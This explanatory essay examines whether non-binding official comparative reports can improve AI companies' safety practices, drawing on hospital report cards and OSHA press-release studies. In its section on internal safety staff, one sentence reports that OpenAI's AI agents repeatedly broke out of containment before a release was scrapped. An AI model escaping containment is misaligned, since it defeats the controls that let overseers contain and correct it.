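# Non-binding public reports as regulation: how comparative assessments of companies can change corporate safety behaviour

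## What a non-binding comparative report is and how it is meant to work

A non-binding comparative report is a publication in which a public body judges several named companies on the same criteria. By itself, it imposes no duty, fine or loss of licence. *Regulatory Shaming*, by the legal scholar Sharon Yadin (2019), describes two similar American practices. The Department of Health and Human Services rates nursing homes from one to five stars, and the Environmental Protection Agency colour-codes factories by how well they comply with environmental rules. A regulator could rate the companies that build AI in a similar way.

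Suppose a regulator decides to publish a comparative report. Its staff collect the safety documents of twelve AI developers and draw up a single list of criteria. One criterion might be whether the company has said which test result would stop a release, in terms that someone else could measure. Another might be whether anyone outside the company checks the tests. Two assessors score each document, the companies get a few weeks to correct factual errors, and the regulator publishes all twelve companies' scores in one table, with the reasons for each score. The company at the bottom receives no order or deadline and may go on selling its models as before. A year later the regulator reviews the documents again.

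Reading and scoring companies' documents is feasible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025), a research paper with no official standing, assessed twelve developers' documents against the same 65 criteria. It is harder to say whether an official table that carries no penalty can change how a company treats safety. That depends on who reads the table and what they do next.

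### What the regulator would read

The main document is the frontier safety framework, a policy in which a developer describes how it will find, assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable ("frontier") models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. In most of these policies, the company names a dangerous capability, promises to test whether a model has it, and commits to certain steps if it does. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

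METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sorts the contents of twelve companies' frameworks into nine elements. All twelve promised safeguards on released models, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven had measures against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven committed to tests that draw out a model's full abilities, which matters because a less thorough test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

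These differences give a report something to compare, but they also make the comparison harder. Cohere and Nvidia emphasise the risks of particular fields of use more than catastrophic risk in general, so criteria written with catastrophe in mind will fit their documents badly.

The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). METR counted twelve in December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found the same twelve in September 2026. By then, twenty companies had promised a framework under commitments that governments and developers agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that six of these companies, including Mistral AI, had published none,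 and that two more, IBM and Samsung, had published narrower documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also reports no published framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai. A regulator would therefore have to decide how to treat companies without a framework, and leaving them out of the table would reward them for not publishing one.

A framework is a standing policy, but companies rewrite theirs often. Anthropic had issued nine versions by July 2026, so an assessor has to say which version a score applies to. A system card is published with a particular model and reports the company's tests, the known risks and the safeguards. Zhu left system cards out of the study because they record practice at a single moment. A regulator would want both documents, since it needs the system card to check whether the company ran the tests it promised in its framework.

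The law now requires companies to publish some of the documents that a comparative report draws on. California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a framework, review it every year, and justify any material change within 30 days. They must also publish their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains. Developers that already include this information in system cards comply, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). In the European Union, companies that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office each update of their framework within five business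 days. None of these duties requires an official to judge which company's framework is better.

### Four properties and some hard cases

A non-binding comparative report is a public document, issued by a public body, with no legal force of its own. In it, the regulator judges several named companies on the same criteria and prints the judgements side by side. Several familiar practices have all but one of these properties, and it is useful to distinguish them because they supply much of the evidence on published ratings.

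The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit campaign group, graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators for its July 2026 index, using a panel of seven experts. The index is public, comparative and without legal force, but it falls outside the definition because no public body backs it. Yadin thinks audiences tend to believe an agency more than a private critic, and points out that courts can review how an agency reached its view. But the same article cites criminological work according to which disapproval from family and friends restrains offenders more than disapproval from a distant official. AI executives might likewise care more about the opinion of respected researchers than that of a ministry. A non-profit's grades are therefore good evidence about the effects of publicity and comparison, but weak evidence about what official authority adds.

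A press release about a fine does not qualify as a non-binding comparative report. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American regulator of workplace safety, once announced $1.9 million in penalties against an aluminium manufacturer and added that the list of violations reflected a workplace that did not put safety first. The announcement was official and very public, but it covered only one company and accompanied a penalty. If the manufacturer's safety later improved, an observer could not easily tell whether its managers were responding to the publicity or the fine.

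With a confidential rating, the regulator or an industry body scores every company but shows the result only to the company concerned, or to a closed group. Customers, investors and journalists don't see the scores, so they cannot react to them. A confidential rating can still work, since executives might care a good deal about a score that their peers can see, but it depends on the reactions of fewer people.

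An anonymised summary of an industry ("five of twelve developers do not say when they would halt a release") is not a comparative report, even if it is public and official, because every executive who reads it can suppose that the criticism is about someone else. In a field this small, however, anonymising the summary may not hide a company's identity. The frameworks are online, so if the summary quotes one of them, a reader can find the company with a search engine.

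The most difficult case is a rating that triggers extra inspections. An inspection is neither a fine nor a loss of licence, but a company has to admit the inspectors and answer their questions. The report can sensibly be treated as non-binding if the regulator chooses to look harder at the weakest company. But if the law requires inspections of every company below a certain score, the score has legal force, and managers may be responding to the inspections rather than the publicity. Yadin counts closer attention from other regulators among the ordinary consequences of bad publicity, along with boycotts and lost business partners. Real schemes are often close to the boundary between binding and non-binding, and their results probably overstate what publication could do alone.

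### Shaming, disclosure and praise

The closest concept in legal scholarship is Yadin's "regulatory shaming", in which a regulatory agency intentionally publishes information about companies' misbehaviour to "convey a normatively negative message to the public, for a regulatory purpose". The company need not have broken a law, since the agency may hold it to a voluntary norm. This is relevant to AI because much of what an assessor would criticise, such as a vague threshold, may be lawful. People at the company don't have to feel ashamed either. The judgement comes from outside the company, and the agency relies on other people to act on it.

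Yadin, who defends shaming by regulators as legitimate, distinguishes it from disclosure rules, under which companies publish facts about themselves and the regulator does not judge them. Food makers in the United States, for example, must print the grams of trans fat on the label, and shoppers judge the figure for themselves. The food regulator would be shaming manufacturers if it ranked them by trans fat and condemned those at the bottom. A label is meant for buyers, but shaming is also aimed at investors, employees, business partners and anyone else who could put pressure on the company.

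The line between shaming and disclosure is not always clear. Yadin admits that a star rating for hospitals may both help patients choose and censure hospitals with many infections, and proposes classifying such cases by how much condemnation the message contains. Yadin also counts as shaming an American rule that makes listed companies publish the ratio of the chief executive's pay to the median employee's, although no official comments on the numbers. A simpler test is whether an official passes judgement, and by that test the rule is disclosure. So is SB 53, which an analysis by the California State Assembly calls a very light-touch approach that relies on transparency. A comparative report would add a judgement of the companies, which California leaves to readers.

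Praise is not, strictly, negative information, but Yadin allows for "soft shaming", in which a regulator gives some companies a label or an award and everyone can see which companies went without. *Should Regulators Shame Companies into Compliance?*, a short essay by Yadin in The Regulatory Review, describes praise as the counterpart to shaming and recommends it for encouraging companies to do more than the law requires. A ranked table both praises and shames, because putting one company at the top places another below it. Most comparative reports therefore involve some shaming, but they can also name a company that handles a problem well and describe how it does so.

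### The argument in five claims

Yadin describes the steps by which shaming should work. The agency reaches the right audience, the audience agrees with the message, and its members then do something that damages the company's reputation and moves it to change. The attempt can fail at any step. For instance, the agency may pick the wrong audience, or the audience may see nothing wrong in what the company did. Yadin's steps end with the company wanting to change. A case for using such reports on safety must also cover what then changes inside the company and in its product, so it rests on five claims.

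1. Outsiders learn something from the report that they could not easily have judged for themselves. Twelve frameworks are a lot of technical reading, and the companies do not share a vocabulary: OpenAI's "High" threshold and Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Level" are not the same thing under two names. The claim is false if investors, journalists and job applicants already ranked the companies in much the same order. It is also false if the scores are mostly noise, so that a second competent panel with the same documents would produce a different table.

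2. People who matter to the company react. Engineers might turn down its job offers, large customers might ask questions before they sign, and legislators might cite the table in a hearing. If nobody whose cooperation the company needs changes their behaviour, this claim fails, however much press coverage the report gets. There is a complication. Executives may act because they expect a reaction, and a prompt repair can prevent the reaction from ever coming, so a quiet response from outsiders does not settle the matter.

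3. Executives therefore give safety more weight. One would look for this in decisions that cost something, such as a later release date or a larger testing budget. A company that answers a low score with a public-relations campaign, or with an attack on the regulator's method, has responded to the report without giving safety any more weight. The word "therefore" can fail separately: the company may have planned the change already, or made it because a new law was about to take effect.

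4. Safety staff can use the report in internal disputes. These are the employees whose job is to find and reduce risks from the product, and they usually do not make the final decision. Imagine a researcher who wants two more weeks of tests before a launch. With the report in hand, the researcher can show a manager that an official assessor found the company's testing thinner than a competitor's. This route does not need customers or investors to notice anything. It leads nowhere if managers give the assessor no credence, or if staff were losing these arguments for reasons that a better document cannot touch, such as a rival's launch date. It could even run backwards, with a manager citing the company's first place in the table as grounds for refusing the extra tests.

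5. The resulting changes make the product safer and do not merely improve the paperwork. A company can raise its score by hiring a careful writer. If scores climb while the company runs the same tests, allows them the same time and ships models with the same weaknesses, the report has failed, even if the other four claims are true. It has failed too if the company pays for progress on the scored criteria by neglecting dangers that nobody scores. This is the hardest of the claims to check for AI. A workplace regulator can count injuries, but the catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks address are ones that nobody can wait to count. An observer has to settle for intermediate facts, such as whether a bad test result has ever delayed a release.

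## Why managers respond to a published rating

When managers decide whether to pay for a safety measure, they can compare its cost with what the company itself would gain from it, such as fewer accidents and lawsuits. A published rating adds another possible gain, because people whose opinion matters to the company may notice a better score. On this simple account, a manager pays for the measure if:

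B + p × s × V > C

B is the benefit that the measure itself brings to the company, and C is its cost. p is the chance that the audience notices the rating, s is the number of points the measure visibly adds to the score, and V is the value to the company of each point of reputation.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI developer is considering two more weeks of tests before a release. The delay would cost $3 million and the tests would save $2 million in later repairs and legal claims, so without a rating the company would skip them. If a regulator publishes scores, the tests would also raise the company's score by four points. Each point is worth $1 million in contracts and recruitment if customers and job candidates notice it, and there is a 50% chance that they will. The rating therefore adds 0.5 × 4 × $1 million, or $2 million, to the expected benefit of the tests. That brings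 the benefit to $4 million, which exceeds the cost, so the company runs the tests without any threat of a fine.

The rating changes this decision because the tests nearly paid for themselves without it. The company would still turn down a measure that cost $10 million. It would also skip the tests if the chance of anyone noticing fell below 25%, or if the assessors could not see that it had run them, since s would then be zero. The company counts harm to other people only where it expects to pay for it. A rating can therefore push managers towards safety without making them count all the damage their product might do.

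Real managers rarely have such numbers, and some hate to come last. Even a confidential report can alert managers to a problem they had missed, so researchers have to compare published reports with confidential ones to learn what publicity adds. Researchers in Wisconsin did this with hospitals.

### The Wisconsin hospital experiment

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a cooperative of employers around Madison that buys hospital care for their staff, published QualityCounts, a report on 24 hospitals. It showed whether each hospital had fewer deaths and complications than expected, about as many, or more, given how ill its patients were. The table listed the best hospitals first and marked them with a coloured band. The Alliance put the report in the Madison newspaper, and employers sent it to their workers' homes.

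Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, compared hospitals rated in a public report with Wisconsin's other 98 general hospitals. They randomly gave each of the 98 either a private report on its own results or no report, and later excluded seven hospitals that lacked usable data. About nine months after publication, they asked chief executives, medical directors and quality directors what their hospitals were doing to improve. Their second paper, *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005), tracked deaths and complications for two years.

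| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in obstetrics, average out of seven | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in cardiac care, average out of four | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in obstetrics that were working to reduce haemorrhage after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in obstetrics that were still worse than expected after two years | 1 of 8 | two-thirds of 15 | almost two-thirds of 12 |

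The hospitals regarded haemorrhage after delivery as a major cause of low maternity scores, so it was an obvious problem to fix. Managers with a private report knew as much about their own hospital's results as managers in the public group, yet far fewer acted. Publicity may not explain the whole gap, because the private reports had less information about other hospitals' results.

The extra work was confined to the areas the report had rated. Hospitals in all three groups put most of their general improvement effort into the same things, such as pain control and preventing falls. Managers in the public group acted on the report even though they thought its data less valid than managers in the other groups did. Those with the lowest scores were the most sceptical.

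The work seems to have helped patients. Among the hospitals in the public report, those whose obstetric results improved had reported an average of 5.7 activities, compared with 2.6 at those whose results stayed the same. Very low scores tend to move back towards the average by chance, but this would also have happened in the other two groups, where most low scorers remained worse than expected.

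Patients, however, did not change hospitals. Hibbard and colleagues compared a total of 2,234 hospital stays from the year before the report and the year after, and found no shift away from the low-rated hospitals. Managers of low-scoring hospitals in the public group had expected this. They had told the researchers that the report would hurt their hospital's public image but not its market share. They were also right about the image, since two years later people who had come across the report were still better than others at naming a highly rated hospital. Nearly half of them had talked to someone about the report, though only 10% had used it to choose or recommend a hospital.

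There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. The 24 hospitals in the public group were chosen by location, not at random. They resembled the others in size and earlier results, but the Alliance had already pressed them to improve, which may have made them more responsive. The Alliance was also their customer, so they had more reason to worry about its criticism than about a stranger's. It covered only about 7.5% of commercially insured people in the area, but it had contracts with every hospital there.

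The most striking result, that seven of eight poor performers were no longer worse than expected, is based on very few hospitals. In a further analysis that adjusted for hospital size and for differences in the variance of the scores, hospitals with public reports had improved by almost the same amount as those with private reports, and both groups had improved more than hospitals with no report. The gap between public and private reports reappeared only when the researchers excluded one large hospital, the only one in the public group whose rating had fallen, and excluding a group's worst result raises its average. The experiment is therefore good evidence that publicity made hospitals do more, at least by their own account, but weaker evidence that it made patients safer than private reports would have.

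Hibbard and colleagues think that a report needs three things to have this effect: wide circulation, a layout that makes the best and worst performers obvious at a glance, and the expectation of another report within a year or two. The first two make people more likely to notice the ratings. The third matters because managers get no credit for an improvement that no later report measures. The Wisconsin managers expected a second report, although the Alliance did not issue one during the two-year study.

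### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

A company may also change its behaviour after reading about another company. This effect, known as general deterrence, could matter more than the effect on the company named, because one announcement can reach hundreds of managers. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, measured it using press releases from the workplace-safety regulator OSHA.

In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade magazines. Where the threshold was $40,000, a factory fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000, except that it was more likely to appear in the news. OSHA had not announced the thresholds, so employers could not aim to stay just below them.

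Johnson examined inspection results over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector, within five kilometres of the one fined. Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit where the original fine was just above the threshold than where it was just below. But OSHA's offices applied the rule loosely, and crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual release, about 1.7 fewer violations, a 73% fall from the average of 2.3 that inspectors otherwise found.

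The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about a fifth to the disappearance of every violation. The effect also shrank with distance, to about 30% when Johnson counted all workplaces within 50 kilometres. The study's best-known figure, that one press release achieves as much as 210 inspections, comes from that wider circle. Johnson told the trade magazine Safety+Health in *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) that OSHA carries out about 311 inspections within such a circle in three years. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%, so a 30% fall at each of those 311 workplaces is worth roughly 200 inspections. The 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* gave a figure of only 40 because Johnson used a much smaller circle. The 210 is therefore a rough conversion that depends on how far the news travels.

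Injuries fell as well. In the draft, Johnson found that the neighbours of a workplace fined just above the threshold had 47% fewer of the inspections that follow a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers.

All the improvement came from places where workers had bargaining power. According to Johnson, a press release led to 1.8 fewer violations at other workplaces within ten kilometres in counties with many unionised workplaces, but made no difference in counties with few. The same split appeared between states without "right-to-work" laws and states with them. These laws weaken unions by letting employees benefit from a union contract without paying dues. Johnson concludes that employers made workplaces safer to avoid costly demands from workers. This is plausible, but strongly unionised areas differ from others in many ways, and Johnson notes that right-to-work states may also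 have other policies that favour employers.

These press releases announced fines, so the study does not show the effect of publicity alone. The comparison around the threshold separates the effect of a release from the effect of the fine on the company that paid it. But a manager who reads that a nearby factory was fined $41,000 learns that inspectors are active in the area, and may fix hazards to avoid a fine rather than bad publicity.

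Johnson offers two arguments against this reading. First, neighbours corrected violations left out of the press release as much as those it mentioned. This suggests that managers were not using the releases to learn which rules OSHA was enforcing most strictly, but a manager who feared any inspection would also correct everything. Second, the publicised workplaces improved too, although their managers already knew about OSHA's inspectors. The evidence for this improvement is thin, because the effect was too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero when Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, a referral or an accident.

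Later research linked publicity directly to enforcement. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied 554 OSHA press releases and more than a million tips from workers. After a release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%, and the inspections that such tips trigger rose by about 14%. The rise occurred only when news outlets covered the release, and mainly in states with strong unions. It faded after about six months, whereas the improvement Johnson found lasted for up to three years, so extra tips cannot explain all of it. They do show that some of the releases' effect came from enforcement.

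Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, told Safety+Health that too many things affect workplace safety for anyone to credit a press release for a drop in injuries. He also doubted that the effect would last. Johnson compared similar workplaces on either side of a threshold, which answers much of the first objection but not the one about fines. A regulator that can publish assessments of AI companies, but cannot inspect or fine them, should expect a smaller effect than 73%, and nobody has measured how much smaller.

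### Whose reaction matters

In the decision rule, V is the value of a good reputation, but a company has a reputation with several groups, which can hurt it in different ways.

Most public ratings are intended for **customers**, and the evidence that customers respond to them is mixed. *What is a star worth to Medicare beneficiaries?* cites an earlier finding that a change in a hospital's position in a magazine ranking changed its number of non-emergency patients by 5%. Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance*, reviewed studies of whether ratings change people's choice of doctor or hospital, and about half found that they do. In one randomised trial, pregnant women who received information about hospitals' caesarean rates were no more likely than others to choose a hospital with a low rate.

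Professional buyers may be more attentive. According to the same review, American health insurers were less likely to sign contracts with heart surgeons whose patients died more often than expected. Starbucks dropped a flavourings supplier a week after OSHA issued a press release about it, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. How hard it is to switch also matters. Most doctors in the Wisconsin study worked with a single hospital, so patients who wanted to change hospitals usually had to change doctors too. For AI, this suggests that a report is more likely to influence a bank or a ministry that is about to sign a contract than someone who uses a chatbot for recipes.

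Pressure from **workers and recruits** is the explanation with the best evidence, because Johnson found an effect only where workers could make demands. But the OSHA releases concerned dangers to the workers themselves. The severe risks in a frontier safety framework mostly threaten other people, and employees may not bargain as hard over those. However, an engineer whom several AI companies want to hire has bargaining power without a union, and can join a company with a better score.

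**Investors** will react if they expect a bad result to cost the company money. The Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories report the toxic chemicals they release, gives investors fairly direct evidence of future costs, since large releases can lead to clean-up bills, lawsuits and stricter permits. A low score for an AI company's safety documents is less direct evidence. An accident may never happen, and if one does, much of the damage may fall on people who cannot make the company pay. At a company such as Microsoft or Amazon, AI safety is also only one of many concerns that affect the share price.

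The influence of **peers** is harder to observe, but it may explain a good deal. The Wisconsin hospitals worked to protect their image even though they didn't expect to lose patients, and professional pride is one obvious reason. Hibbard and colleagues also give practical reasons, since a hospital with a poor reputation may struggle to recruit doctors and nurses or to raise donations. In Johnson's draft, press releases had no effect on workplaces in other sectors, even nearby ones, which suggests that managers pay attention to companies like their own.

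Hospitals readily pursue a better position among their peers when doing so takes little effort, as a recent case shows. In 2019 an American registry of stroke patients invited its hospitals to publish their results. Mullen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes* that participation more than doubled after the magazine *US News & World Report* promised credit in its hospital rankings to those that published. In the decision rule, s was certain and C was small. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, since the programme was new and still growing.

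Legislators and officials can threaten a company with fines or stricter rules, which are worse than a bad score. In 2015 OSHA proposed fines against DuPont after four workers died at a Texas plant, and David Michaels, then head of the agency, used the press release to condemn the company's safety systems. Michaels told Safety+Health that DuPont's chief executive came to see him as a result. When England's government published hospital waiting times and named poor performers, waits fell compared with Wales, which had no such policy, according to a study that Prang and colleagues include. But England also set targets and imposed sanctions, so, as with the OSHA releases, the effect of publicity alone is unclear. An AI company might respond to a report that carries no penalties because it expects legislators to read it and write stricter rules. Such a report would lose its influence once executives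 concluded that no law was coming.

### Why some reports changed little

The best-known disappointment is Cleveland Health Quality Choice, a programme of public report cards in which Cleveland's hospitals took part. Prang and colleagues summarise several studies of its effects. Mortality fell by 0.21 percentage points every six months in Cleveland and by 0.18 points in the rest of Ohio, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Hospitals with the worst ratings showed no clear improvement in deaths within 30 days of admission. Another study found that deaths in hospital among heart-attack patients fell by 4.1 percentage points, but deaths after discharge rose by 3.0 points and the 30-day figure hardly changed. Counting only deaths in hospital would therefore have made the programme look successful.

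Metcalfe, Rios Diaz and colleagues (2018) reviewed the whole field for the medical research network Cochrane in *Impact of public release of performance data*, and judged the evidence inadequate to guide policy directly. The review included 12 studies covering 7,570 providers and 3.3 million clinical encounters, according to the medical news outlet NZ Doctor. It found no evidence on whether publishing the data has harmful side effects or on how organisations that buy health care respond.

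Prang and colleagues included a wider range of studies, 45 in all, and were more positive. They rated the evidence that public reporting stimulates improvement work as strong for primary care clinics and moderate for hospitals, where about half the studies found a benefit. A drawback is that they counted studies by whether the effects were statistically significant, so a small study that could not have detected a modest benefit counts as much against reporting as a large study that ruled one out.

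Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Effects are easiest to find in what managers do, harder to find in the care patients receive, and hardest to find in whether patients survive. *Public Reporting on the Quality of Care* concludes that Korean hospitals restored blood flow in more heart-attack patients after public reporting began, but that mortality did not change significantly. Mullen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2,423 American hospitals. Patients received all the recommended stroke treatments in 95.2% of cases at hospitals that published their results and 92.3% at those that did not, but their outcomes were about the same. Publication may explain little of the difference in treatment, because hospitals chose whether to publish, and those that did had won far more quality awards before the programme began.

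In a randomised trial in Ontario, public report cards made no measurable difference to heart-attack care, yet 30-day mortality was 2.5 percentage points lower. Either the hospitals improved something the researchers did not measure, or the result, which only just reached statistical significance, was due to chance.

A fall in deaths after publication may also continue an earlier trend. Prang and colleagues report that mortality for three common conditions was falling by 0.23 percentage points a quarter when the American government's Hospital Compare website published only what care hospitals gave, but by only 0.09 points a quarter after the site added death rates. Simply comparing deaths before and after the change would have credited publication with an improvement that had actually slowed. The same caution applies to the 41% fall in mortality that followed New York's first reports on heart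 surgery, which the review *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* treats as some of the most influential evidence for publication.

The reports themselves also differed. Hibbard and colleagues argue that most public reports are too complicated to threaten anyone's reputation, whereas theirs ranked hospitals plainly and reached people's homes. Their report also exposed a problem managers could act on. A hospital can train its staff to deal with haemorrhage after delivery, but a manager who learns only that too many patients die may not know where to begin. Similarly, a finding that an AI company's framework never states which test result would stop a release is easier to act on than a low overall grade.

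Finally, later reports can have less effect than the first. A study in the review by Prang and colleagues found that Korea's national caesarean rate fell by 0.81% after the first release of hospitals' rates, but did not fall after later releases. Hospitals may have made the easy changes first, or the reports may have lost their novelty. A regulator that sees a good response to its first report on AI companies should not assume that the second will achieve as much.

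## How a report can strengthen safety staff inside a company

Safety staff who think a test is too weak have to persuade the people who control the budget and the release date, and they often fail.

After resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, Jan Leike described losing such arguments. He had co-led the company's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control, and OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Leike said the team had been "struggling for compute" and safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A regulator producing a non-binding report could have asked OpenAI every year how much computing power the team had received and published the answer next to competitors' figures, though it could not have enforced the promise.

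### From a published finding to a decision

A hypothetical AI company is about to release a model. Its biosecurity team has tested whether the model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, but only by asking it questions. The team wants two more weeks to test the model with search tools and repeated attempts, which may reveal abilities that simple questions miss. The head of product, who has already announced a 1 September launch, refuses.

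In July a regulator publishes a comparative report. The assessors write that the company's biology tests are too weak to support its safety claims, and that a named rival does test its models with tools. The following then happens:

1. A board member reads the finding and asks the chief executive whether it is true.
2. The chief executive does not know, and asks the safety team.
3. The team brings a plan that it wrote months ago. The test will take two weeks and cost $400,000, and the launch will move to 15 September.
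4. The team adds that the assessors will read the model's system card before next July's report, so they will see whether the company ran the test.
5. The chief executive approves the plan.

The model and the proposed test are the same as when the head of product refused. Real companies sometimes stop a launch this late. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, citing safety concerns, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. But it did so after its AI agents had repeatedly broken out of containment, not because of a bad grade.

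The safety team in the example gained information, outside authority, a comparison with a rival and a deadline. The information was new to the board but not to the team, because a manager with a launch to protect can easily fail to pass on bad news. Staff occasionally learn something too. In Indonesia, factory managers learned about their own emissions from a public rating. Staff are less likely to learn something new when the assessors have read only what the company has written.

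An outside report helps because executives may discount requests from safety staff, who can seem to want more testing whatever the circumstances. The assessors gain nothing from a two-week delay for testing, so executives have less reason to discount their findings. Executives may act on a finding even if they doubt it, as the Wisconsin hospital managers did.

If a report's comparison table shows that a rival runs a safety test, the safety team can use it to answer the objection that the test is impractical, and partly answer the objection that competitors will get ahead while the company runs it. A table can also hurt the team's case if it shows that no other company runs the test, because the head of product can then argue that the company is in line with its industry.

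Without a deadline, a chief executive can agree to the test in principle and put it off until the next model. The prospect of another report makes delay harder if the report will come soon and cover recent work. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004) point out in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* that New York's health department did not publish its 1999 heart-surgery results until September 2002. With a three-year lag, an AI company could release several models before a report assessed the first.

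A report does not supply the remedy for a weakness it identifies. If the board asks about the weakness and the safety team has no plan ready, the communications department may well answer first.

### New York's heart-surgery reports

In 1989, New York became the first American state to collect and publish death rates after coronary bypass surgery. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) uses the state's experience to examine why hospitals respond to published results.

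The state records whether each bypass patient died in hospital and which of roughly 40 conditions, such as diabetes or kidney failure, they had. Statisticians use these conditions to predict each patient's chance of dying. To calculate a risk-adjusted death rate, Cutler and colleagues divide a hospital's actual death rate by its predicted rate and multiply the result by the state average. If 4% of a hospital's patients died when the prediction was 2%, and the state average was 2.5%, the risk-adjusted rate would be 5%. The health department published rates for hospitals and individual surgeons. It identified hospitals that were significantly better or worse than average but did not rank them.

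The hospitals that the state marked as worse had averaged a risk-adjusted death rate of 3.8%. That rate fell by 1.2 percentage points in the year after the state first marked them, and it was still lower in the third year. As in Wisconsin, some of the improvement among the worst-scoring hospitals was probably due to chance.

Mark Chassin, who had co-written an early study of the programme, described in 2002 how four New York hospitals went about improving. In passages that Bevan and Hamblin quote, he wrote that "market forces played no role". Insurers did not use the figures to steer patients to better hospitals, and patients did not avoid hospitals with high mortality. Almost all the hospitals that used the data to improve were ones the state had named as poor performers.

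In 2006 the leaders of Long Island Jewish Medical Center noticed that death rates for some of its heart-valve operations were well above the state average and ordered a review of the whole heart-surgery programme. *Journey to top performance* (Moravick, Dlugacz and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2009–2011 the hospital had the lowest valve-surgery mortality in the state.

UMass Memorial, a hospital in Massachusetts, made more drastic changes after poor published results and a run of news stories. It stopped heart surgery for six weeks and hired consultants and senior surgeons from other hospitals to examine the programme. They made 68 main recommendations, including a complete overhaul of how the hospital managed quality (Lindenauer, *Public reporting and pay-for-performance programs in perioperative medicine*), and the hospital's heart surgeons left.

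Both cases fit the first steps of the mechanism, in which a bad public result makes the people in charge ask questions. They are weaker evidence for the later steps, in which staff already have the answer, because senior leadership began the work at Long Island Jewish and UMass Memorial needed outsiders to find out what was wrong.

Hospitals with average scores received the same detailed data about their own patients, but Chassin thought that most of them made little use of it, probably because an average result gives a board nothing to ask about. A quality manager who wants money for a new procedure has to explain why a hospital that the state rated average should pay for it. Cutler and colleagues found no improvement at hospitals rated better than average either.

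However, the 41% fall in the state's mortality after the first reports included the best and middling performers as well as the worst, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*. Publication may not explain all of this fall, since a study that Cutler and colleagues cite found a similar one in Massachusetts between 1990 and 1992, before that state published any results.

Cutler and colleagues also disagree with Chassin about whether poorly rated hospitals lost patients. They found that a hospital did about five fewer bypass operations a month, or 10% of its usual number, in the year after the state first rated it worse than average. The drop was among healthier patients, who have more time to choose a hospital. Bypass surgery is very profitable, so some hospitals may have improved to win this business back. However, Cutler and colleagues suggest that the number may have fallen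 because surgeons at these hospitals chose to operate less.

Scotland also published comparisons of hospitals' results, but its reports were explicitly not league tables and were written to avoid harming any hospital's reputation. Few people read them. Two evaluations found that hospital staff and the boards that oversaw the hospitals rarely used the figures. Bevan and Hamblin see this as a sign that information has little effect unless it threatens a reputation. But staff had other reasons to ignore the Scottish figures, which were based on poor data and made too little allowance for how ill patients were.

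The New York results suggest that a report on AI companies that identifies only the worst performers will do little for safety staff at the other companies. An assessor can avoid this by naming a specific weakness at every company, including the highest-rated one.

### What quality staff gained

The closest hospital equivalent of an AI company's safety team is the quality department, which looks for ways to make care safer but does not run the wards. In *The impact of quality reporting programs on hospital operations*, Pham, Coughlan and O'Malley (2006) asked executives and staff at 36 American hospitals how reporting programmes had affected their work. Half of the quality officers said it had become easier to lobby management for resources, although they still did not have enough. Pham told the trade site Clinician.com that these officers were finally starting to get respect from doctors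 and nurses.

Jan Brewer, who directed quality improvement at Mission Hospital in California, used the workload from reporting programmes to justify hiring another full-time employee, much as the mechanism predicts. Brewer worked out how long staff needed to extract data from each patient's chart. A typical database took an hour per patient, so a request for data on 200 patients took 200 hours. Brewer put the figures for every reporting programme into a table and showed it to the hospital's executives, who approved the new position.

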